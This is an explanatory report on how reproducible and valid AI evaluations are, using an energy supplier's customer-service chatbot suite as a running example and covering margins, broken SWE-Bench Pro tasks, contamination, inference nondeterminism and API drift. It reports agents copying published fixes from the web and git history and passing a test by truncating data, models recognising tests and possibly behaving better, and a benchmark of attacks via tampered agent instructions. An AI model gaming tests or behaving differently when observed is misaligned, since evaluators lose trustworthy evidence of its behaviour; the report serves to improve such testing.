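
A guard band is a buffer between the limit and the score needed to pass. For a model with a pass rate near the 95% limit, one run of 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.97 points. To keep the chance of approving a model exactly at the limit to about 5%, the regulator would add 1.645 × 0.97, or 1.6 points, and require 96.6% (483 passes). It could also place an equal band below the limit, fail any model that scored 93.4% or less, and treat scores in between as inconclusive.

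Both laboratories' results fall in that middle zone, so the regulator gets two matching findings that 500 prompts are too few to decide, instead of a pass and a fail. The supplier's original 96.2% would also have been inconclusive.

Guard bands sometimes reject models that meet the limit. A model that truly passes 97% of prompts would miss the 96.6% mark in about a quarter of runs. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) calls the chance of rejecting a good item the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk, and allows acceptance limits to be set to balance the two. The JCGM notes that designing such a test is often not purely technical, because it depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. An unnecessary delay to a chatbot mainly hurts the supplier, whereas a leaked account number hurts a customer who had no say in the test. This favours a wide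 band above the limit.

The practice is well established for physical measurements. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK accreditation body UKAS, includes guard-band factors and an appendix on the problem with decision rules that ignore measurement uncertainty. It also has a worked example for discrete measurements, which are closer to the supplier's count of passes than lengths or weights are.

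The supplier could halve the band to 0.8 points by increasing the number of prompts to 2,000, but that calculation leaves out variation between laboratories. If s_L is 0.8 points, the band is 2.1 points with 500 prompts and 1.5 points with 2,000. Past a certain number of prompts, making the laboratories' environments more alike narrows the band more than adding prompts does.

### Can a margin hide a real failure?

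Whoever sets a margin decides how strict it is, and a small change can reverse a conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model variants. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, a measure of prediction error, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of five percentage points, the same as the smallest effect the test was meant to rule out, and acknowledges that its result is therefore compatible with an effect of that size.

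Fixing the margin in advance prevents people from adjusting it to fit the result, but they can still choose a bad one. The regulator, rather than the supplier, should therefore set the margin and publish the reasons for it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a variant known to be different and checked that the test could tell it apart. A laboratory could do the same by running the suite on a deliberately weakened copy of the supplier's model. If the copy's results still agreed with the original's within the margin, the margin would be too wide.

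A harder problem is that a total score counts all failures equally, so five leaked account numbers could fall within even a one-point margin.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, give a good example of what a total can conceal. Their benchmark tests whether an agent acts unsafely when an attacker has tampered with the instructions and files it works from. They ran the same 60 cases three times with one agent, and the attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases. They conclude that the overall result is reasonably robust.

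The results for the six types of risk differed between the first two runs, even though the runs look identical overall. Successful attacks involving data and outputs rose from two to six out of ten, while those involving poisoned knowledge sources and other supply-chain components fell from four to one. Together, the changes across all six types imply that at least 12 of the 60 cases had a different outcome in the second run. Jin and colleagues also report that 27 of their 30 narrower categories varied by no more than one case, but each category contained only two cases, so this is weak evidence of stability.

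The obvious remedy is a separate margin for each type of failure, which for most failures would require either larger groups of prompts or wider margins, because small groups give noisy results. With ten prompts in a group, a single changed outcome moves the score by ten percentage points.

There should be no margin for the worst failures. One confirmed leak at either laboratory should count against the supplier, even if the other laboratory saw none. The laboratories would also need to repeat the prompts that test for these failures many times. If a prompt makes the model leak an account number in 10% of attempts, two laboratories that each try it once have an 81% chance of both missing the leak. Twenty-two attempts would give about a 90% chance of catching it. Repeating prompts this often is practical for a few dozen dangerous ones, but not for the whole suite.

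### When inconsistency is itself a safety problem

ISO treats variation between runs as measurement error because it assumes that a laboratory measures exactly the same item each time. With a language model, some of that variation is the product's own behaviour. If the supplier's model gives the wrong refund terms one time in ten, for example, some customers will be given the wrong terms.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure consistency in its own right. It reports its own tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, which found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. It describes these findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks.

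They argue mainly that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One model might always fail on the same 20 of the supplier's 500 prompts, while another has a 4% chance of failing on each prompt. Both average 96%. The supplier can fix the first model's weaknesses or pass those questions to its staff, but it can't do either with the second, because any conversation might go wrong.

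A margin on the average score would barely distinguish the two models. The first would score exactly 480 in every run and the second would usually score within a point or two of that, so a regulator could approve either one without learning which it had.

Agents on longer tasks can be far less consistent. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The last figure matters most to a user who needs the agent to work every time.

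Princeton University recommends running every task repeatedly (its researchers used five runs) and reporting how much each task's results vary, the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. A score often doesn't show severity. In transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, the researchers found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the energy regulator wants to know about.

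The objection is right about the average score, but a regulator can apply the same margin method to consistency. For example, it could require the supplier to report the share of prompts that the model passes in all five runs. The model with 20 fixed weaknesses would score 96%, while the one that fails at random would score about 82% (0.96⁵). The regulator could set a pass mark for this figure too, and a second laboratory could check it within a separate margin.

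## The case for putting the validity of the test before its reproducibility

Suppose the energy supplier shortened one tariff's refund period from 30 days to 14, but its engineers forgot to update the scoring rules for the 20 prompts about that tariff. A model that gives customers the correct period would fail all 20 prompts, while a model that gives the old period would pass. Every laboratory that reruns version 1.0 would get the same wrong result, because the mistake is part of the suite. On the validity-first view, the regulator should look for mistakes like this before it checks whether others can reproduce the score.

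A rerun requirement could also make suites worse. Open-ended conversations vary from run to run and need a language model to grade them. If a supplier's approval depends on two laboratories' results agreeing, the supplier has a reason to replace these conversations with multiple-choice questions about refund terms, because a simple program grades the answers the same way everywhere. The new suite would be easier to reproduce, but the regulator would learn less from it about how the model treats a customer who is angry or lying.

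### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

The best evidence that a widely used test can be badly wrong comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. It gives an agent a real software project and a description of a change to make, then runs hidden tests on the agent's code. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

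An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In a separate review, five experienced software engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so any faults there would add to both figures.

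OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Some tests require details that the prompt never specified. Some prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. These three kinds of fault cause correct work to fail, while the fourth, a test that checks too little, allows incomplete work to pass.

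For a customer-service suite, failing correct work is usually a safer mistake than passing faulty work. But in a test of whether a model can write malware, a low score counts as evidence of safety, so a test that rejects working malware makes the model look safer than it is.

OpenAI had a reason to dislike SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on it and 64 to 84 on other tests. But Scale AI, which released the benchmark and had the opposite interest, also found widespread faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total. The 66% includes 223 tasks where only the grading files were changed, so it isn't an estimate of how many tasks gave wrong results.

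One of their repairs shows that a wrong result can be reproducible. The task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions didn't tell agents to remove the ".app" from "Sample.app", and every agent setup failed. Once engineers added the missing rule, all five systems they tried solved the task. Before that, any number of laboratories could have reproduced the score of zero. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes running the benchmark independently with the same setup for every model. This removed differences between developers' harnesses but couldn't fix a task like this one.

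Tests can pass wrong answers as reliably as right ones. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro. An AI agent looked for requirements that an attempt had missed and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted against the attempt only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour it tested. By this standard, 1,545 of the passes (34.4%) were wrong, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

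In one of these attempts, the benchmark's test checked only that some compressed data was shorter than a baseline. The agent passed the test by cutting off the end of the data, which ruined it. A grader that only looks for "14 days" in the supplier's refund answers has the same weakness, because it would pass an answer that mentions 14 days and then wrongly refuses the refund. Language models wrote and judged the new tests, so some of the 1,545 verdicts may be wrong, although anyone can rerun the test behind each one.

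### Answers copied from the web

A task can be sound and still measure the wrong thing if the agent can look up the answer. Jain studied this in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and had its own model, Composer 2.5, in the comparison. An AI auditor that wasn't shown which attempts had passed read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. It classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved rather than worked out.

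The model found the published fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's git history in 9%. The git history records every change to the code, and it included changes made after the bug was reported. Jain then sealed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% overstates how much copying inflated the score. Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying. Dan and colleagues saw much the same with another frontier model, which copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, 237 of those results held up.

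Cursor has a commercial interest, and the same article promotes its private benchmark. But the result was also embarrassing for Cursor, since its own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point under the same restrictions, which suggests that the restrictions didn't make the tasks themselves much harder. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

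A laboratory that kept Cursor's original evaluation conditions, as the EU *Code of Practice*'s definition of reproducibility requires, would have left the network open, confirmed the 87.1% and missed the problem. A laboratory that normally uses stricter conditions would have got a different score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, describes running that older benchmark without network access and with later git history removed. A 14-point gap between the two laboratories' scores would have led both to look for the cause.

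Whether looking up a fix is cheating depends on what the score is used to claim. Programmers routinely search the web, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. The 87.1% may be a fair measure of how often the agent delivers working code for a bug that someone has already fixed, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent can fix a new one.

### Published tests and secret tests

Cutting off network access doesn't help if the model learned the answers in training, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports using GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the problem. Google's model did so for one task given only the task's identification number.

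Contamination can also hide other faults in a test. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the prompt did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter in its reasoning, and the software version that introduced it. A model not trained on the project would probably have failed, so the broken task rewarded exposure to the answer. Every laboratory gets the same inflated score because it tests the same weights.

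If the supplier publishes its 500 prompts, anyone can rerun them, but developers can also train on them, even by accident. *Position* (2025) calls leakage and contamination the most important and difficult problems in evaluating generative AI. If the supplier keeps the prompts secret, outsiders can't find the faulty ones. OpenAI's reviewers found the task with the two spaces only because they could read the hidden test.

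In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which test designers keep the questions, answer keys and scoring rules private but publish what the test is meant to measure and their evidence that it does so. They cite precedents including the SAT (the American university admissions test) and NIST's face recognition tests. The proposal addresses training on the test but not bad questions, since the extra space was in the part that would stay private. An independent reviewer would still have to read the questions in confidence.

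NIST is now extending the blind approach to other kinds of AI through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026. Under NIST's (2026) road map, data owners supply an unpublished dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests: interpreting images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), helping to curate human genetic variants, and recognising public-safety events in images. Participation is voluntary, and none of the three is an assurance suite for a product.

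AITE deals well with contamination but not with other threats to validity. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting performance on its tasks to be similar on new data and tasks. Other laboratories can't rerun the tests without the data, so users of the scores have to trust NIST's procedures. NIST could share the data with a second trusted laboratory, but each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

Testing a closed model raises another difficulty, because the laboratory has to send its secret prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google DeepMind has tried. Outside evaluators tested a small Gemini model inside a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators. OpenMined's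 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Singapore's AI Safety Institute as one of the evaluators. The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so a cautious regulator might want to see it work on another provider's. If it does, a second laboratory could rerun a secret suite on a closed model without revealing the prompts to the developer or seeing the model's weights.

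### Models that recognise a test

Even a secret, well-written prompt can look like a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, threatens validity if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Jain gives an example of how the environment can reveal a test. An agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the machine had a newer version of the program in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the fix.

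Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use (413 were tests and 333 were real). The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

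The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, which changed how often it complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. The same paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

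Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it covers distinguish test prompts from real ones in their internal activity, and a model can make that distinction without writing it down.

A second laboratory would send the supplier's model the same 500 prompts, and they would look just as artificial. It would be more useful to ask the model to sort the supplier's test conversations from real ones, as Li and colleagues did with published benchmarks. If the model can't tell them apart, evaluation awareness is unlikely to explain a good score. If it can, the score may still be right, but the regulator should want evidence from real conversations before relying heavily on it.

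### How closely a test matches real use

A test can also mislead when the tested system differs from the one people use. Most tests access a model through its API, the interface for programmers, while most people use a chat website that adds its own instructions and filters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave the same OpenAI model 401 prompts from two bias and safety benchmarks through both the API and the chat website, with and without web search, three times each.

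Without search, the website's answers were slightly less accurate than the API's on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points and, on one benchmark, reversed which interface did better. The model also often answered prompts in one setting that it had refused in another. The study covers one model and users who had not logged in, so the differences may be larger or smaller in other products. But a laboratory that tests only through the API could reproduce the API score exactly without finding out whether customers get the same behaviour.

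*The reality gap*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, examines how faithfully a test environment can mirror a live market, using the example of an investigation into whether an online marketplace unfairly favours its own products. Oxera considers a perfect copy of the marketplace infeasible, because the ranking software interacts with live advertising auctions, changing prices and users' reactions, and because privacy law pushes companies towards synthetic data.

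Oxera would instead measure how far the test environment departs from the live market by working out which factors best predict a product's ranking in each. In its made-up figures, ownership by the platform has an importance of 0.35 in the live market and 0.05 in the test environment. An investigator who relied on the test would miss most of the favouritism, however many times they reran it.

This method needs live data, which the energy supplier doesn't have before launch. The supplier could compare its prompts with old conversations between customers and human staff, although people may write differently to a machine. A small supervised trial would give better evidence, at some risk to the customers who take part.

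### Which faults a rerun can catch

An exact rerun misses nearly all of these faults. If two laboratories agree because they share a faulty suite, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. But a laboratory doesn't have to copy everything. Dan and colleagues found test software that crashed after starting as many as 128 parallel processes, and other tests that ran out of memory. They also found that one task's files lacked a software module, which matters only when the network is closed. A laboratory that deliberately used a different machine or closed the network could expose such faults without knowing about them first.

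| Fault | Can a rerun under changed conditions catch it? | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Test software fails on some machines | Yes, on a different machine | Read the error logs |
| The agent can look up the answer | Yes, with the network and later history closed | Read what the agent did |
| Customers use a different interface | Yes, through the customers' interface | Test the finished product |
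| The prompt and scoring rule disagree | No | Compare the two and read rejected answers |
| The scoring rule passes wrong answers | No | Regrade passing answers with new tests |
| The model trained on the test | No | Write new, unpublished prompts |
| The model recognises the test | Only if the changes make it look like real use | Compare with real conversations |

The "no" entries apply to a laboratory that only compares scores. If the laboratory also reads the answers, running the suite can expose faults that reading the prompts does not. Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests. They then ran four agent setups on every task and had an AI judge examine the failures. The second step flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first step had missed, because some faults became visible only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the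 test rejected it.

Poor reproducibility also limits how precise a valid claim can be. If the supplier's model scores 96% in one run and 92% in the next, a single run can't establish that it passes at least 95% of the time, however good the prompts are. The same suite can still support a less precise claim, for example that the model sometimes leaks account numbers.

Putting validity first also has a practical problem, because nobody can finish checking it. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, yet a later audit of 138 problems that a strong model often failed found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Checking also takes a lot of time. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours each. A regulator that waited for proof of validity would never approve anything, and a supplier could dismiss any bad result by disputing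 the test.

Reviewing a sample of the suite costs less than a rerun, so the regulator should first have someone outside the company read some of the prompts, scoring rules and graded answers, including answers that passed. In the supplier's suite, a reader with the current tariff sheet could find the outdated refund period in an afternoon.

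## Whether a model can be made to give the same answers twice

Even after the energy supplier has corrected its scoring rules, a laboratory that sends the same prompts to the same model may get different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs the model normally picks tokens partly at random. The rest comes from the way computers add numbers. Engineers can now remove most of it, but only on machines they control.

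### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 and adds one 4 at a time, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 each time, and the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,238 up to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

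A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for every token, using a GPU, a chip with many cores that work in parallel. When a server has many requests to process together, the software can give each core whole sums to do. When it has only a few, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The number of requests processed together depends on how many people are using the server, so a customer can get a different answer just because the server is busier.

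The effect on a token's probability is usually small, but it matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same model answered the same question twice. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was just ahead, by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two answers can differ from that point on.

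Long answers are more likely to diverge because they contain more near-ties. If p is the chance that any one token changes, the chance that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is:

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of changing, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of changing and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 63%. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, used this calculation to predict how often answers would differ between GPUs. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate. They also found that reducing rounding error tenfold reduces the number of changed tokens only about tenfold, so more precise arithmetic makes changes rarer but never rules them out.

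Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because in Yuan and colleagues' example the most likely token changed between runs. A fixed random seed doesn't solve it either, because it fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. If the stack draws 0.48 and picks "know" whenever the draw is below that word's probability, it picks "know" at a probability of 49.75% but another word at 46.64%.

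Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The result changed only when the batch size did. The lab therefore disputes a common explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that results vary because a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. This finding helps a testing laboratory, which can't control which core finishes first but can control the batch size, at least on its own machines.

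### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. At that point 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

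The lab then rewrote the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers, so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, a property called batch invariance. The hardest to rewrite was attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. Standard software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer, larger groups when it is busy. The new version always uses groups of 256, with a smaller one at the end. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

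The fix made the model slower. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. An extra 16 seconds hardly matters for a test suite, but a company with millions of customers would have to rent many more GPUs if its model took 60% longer. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown, in which adding one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch through the slower software and cut its throughput by 56%.

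Researchers are looking for faster methods. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, checks it against a replay with a fixed batch shape, and redoes any part that doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape so that the standard fast software can add numbers in the same order each time. Until such methods are common, the supplier would probably switch batch invariance on for the test and off for its customers. The two versions should behave almost identically, and the laboratory could check this by also running the suite in the normal mode and comparing the scores.

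### Batch size, GPUs and numerical precision

Two laboratories may also use different numbers and types of GPU. In a study presented at NeurIPS 2025, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models used BF16, a common format that stores each number in 16 bits. One model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across the setups.

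This figure is larger than usual because the benchmark has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and the model writes very long chains of reasoning. On the other four benchmarks, the standard deviation was between 0.4 and 2.3 points for all the models.

When the same model answered 500 maths problems under different setups, the wording of its answers differed for 99.6% of the problems, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only one percentage point. A regulator that required identical outputs would have rejected almost every answer in a rerun, even though the overall score was close to the original.

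Yuan and colleagues made answers more consistent by calculating with more digits. With FP32, a 32-bit format, the share of problems with differing answers fell from 99.6% to 5.8% according to the paper's appendix, or 2.2% according to its main text. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs, so they propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

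For evaluators with enough computing power, they also recommend the simpler approach of running the test many times at a normal temperature and reporting the average. For the model with the nine-point deviation, averaging 64 runs on the same 30 problems reduced the deviation between setups to 0.4 points, even with 16-bit numbers. A regulator that needs only matching scores can therefore get them through repetition, without requiring identical outputs. This supports the case for accepting agreement within a margin.

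None of the models in the study had more than eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so the effect may be larger or smaller in the biggest commercial systems.

### What vLLM's guarantee covers

vLLM, the open-source serving software that both experiments used, now has its own batch-invariant mode. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page limited the mode to NVIDIA's H-series and B-series GPUs. The current page adds older NVIDIA chips, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel GPUs, and lists tested models from families such as DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS. The mode is still in beta. It also works at temperatures above zero if the user sets a seed, so a laboratory can reproduce random-looking answers as well as temperature-zero ones.

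*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits, the raw scores from which a serving stack calculates token probabilities, under four kinds of change: altering the batch, processing a prompt in pieces of a different size, processing text all at once instead of token by token, and reusing stored work from an earlier request. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons matched in every bit on a single type of GPU. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative versions of the attention software.

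| Software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default mode | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode with FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode with Triton | 784 | 447 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Llama 3.1 is on vLLM's list, but Gemma 3 is not. Different logits don't always produce different text, but a laboratory that switched on the mode for Gemma would be wrong to assume that this had removed all the variation.

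Qin and colleagues built their own serving software, Vosti, and back it with a machine-checked proof that batching and stored work don't affect the logits. Vosti currently runs on only one GPU at a time and is slower than vLLM's default mode. Qin and colleagues also point out that a deterministic system can be wrong, since software that always returned zeros would meet their definition of determinism.

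Getting identical answers every time on one machine doesn't guarantee the same answers on another. The guarantee on vLLM's *Reproducibility* page covers only the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, and Qin and colleagues limit their proof in much the same way. A new software version may add numbers in a different order. According to Cooper and colleagues, software libraries also choose a different method of multiplication for each type of GPU, and the circuits that do most of the multiplying round differently from one GPU generation to the next, in ways that the manufacturer doesn't document.

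Cooper and colleagues ran three small models at temperature zero on three types of NVIDIA GPU with identical software. Answers differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. An existing method, LayerCast, reduced this to 0.51% or less. Their own method, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions and avoids the chip's fastest circuits. With ReproFuse, answers differed on only one problem across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. Cooper and colleagues describe matching results across chips from different manufacturers as an open problem.

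They also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic in the chat template, the standard text that a serving stack wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date, so runs on different days sent the model slightly different prompts. In one case this alone changed the answers to 37.6% of problems. The supplier and the laboratory will almost never test on the same day, so they should agree on a fixed date for any template that includes one.

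### Models that a laboratory can reach only through an API

If the supplier's model is available only through an API, the provider controls the hardware, the software and the batch size, and the laboratory can't switch on a batch-invariant mode. Asking for a particular version of the model only partly helps. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, a version identifier fixes the weights, but the infrastructure around them can still change, with "minor differences in observable behavior".

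The same paper used a language model as a judge and checked whether it gave the same full ranking each time. On shared services, repeated rankings matched 74% to 88% of the time. When the model handled one request at a time, they matched in 98.7% of comparisons, excluding malformed replies. Heavier batching made the rankings about as unstable as on the shared services, although the paper doesn't claim that batching caused the instability on those services.

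Providers can also make larger changes without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists safety updates, cost-cutting and new infrastructure as possible reasons. It also cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates.

Hosts can cut costs through quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Hosts of the same open-weight model may use 16, 8 or 4 bits, and some don't disclose which. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that hosts may fine-tune the model, add safety filters, change the default temperature or send some requests to a related model.

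Chat templates are another source of differences, because a model trained with one template may perform worse with another. *AgentProv* (2026) checked 75 services that host open-weight models by comparing the number of input tokens each one reported with the number the official template should produce. According to Parikh's *Forty Questions* (2026), 44% of the services didn't match the official template, and some were adding hidden instructions. A mismatch means the model received text that the tester didn't send, though this isn't always a fault.

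### Anthropic's three faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes the best-documented case of a model changing while its name stayed the same. Three faults made Claude's answers worse in August and early September, and none of them involved a new version of the model.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. At those rates, the fault would have affected about four of the supplier's 500 prompts in early August and about 80 in the worst hour.

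The second fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes made the serving stack discard the most likely token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on. In December 2024, Anthropic had found a related problem that sometimes removed the most likely token even at temperature zero.

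The effect also depended on the host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The second fault affected neither service. A laboratory that tested Claude through Google's service would almost certainly have missed problems that customers of Anthropic's own API were having.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline. The company says this was because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. A regulator can draw a similar lesson, because an independent rerun in July would not have shown how the service performed in late August.

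### Testing whether two services run the same model

A laboratory can check which model it is talking to before it compares scores. Parikh does this with 96 one-word questions such as "Name a color". Each model has characteristic habits in its answers, and the method gives each candidate model m a score:

score(m) = Σ log((n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V))

For each answer the service gives, n is the number of times model m gave the same answer in earlier samples, and N is the number of samples for that question. V is one more than the number of different answers to that question across all the models. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out the right model. Forty answers were enough to pick the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

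In October 2026, Parikh applied this method to 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, at a total cost of $7.20. The results matched the advertised model for 92 services. One service was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and another seemed to be running the right model with its reasoning switched off. Two cases remained unexplained, including the French developer Mistral's own service for one of its models. Of the 92 services that passed, 18 answered differently from other hosts of the same model, so confirming which model a service runs does not show that it would reproduce another host's results.

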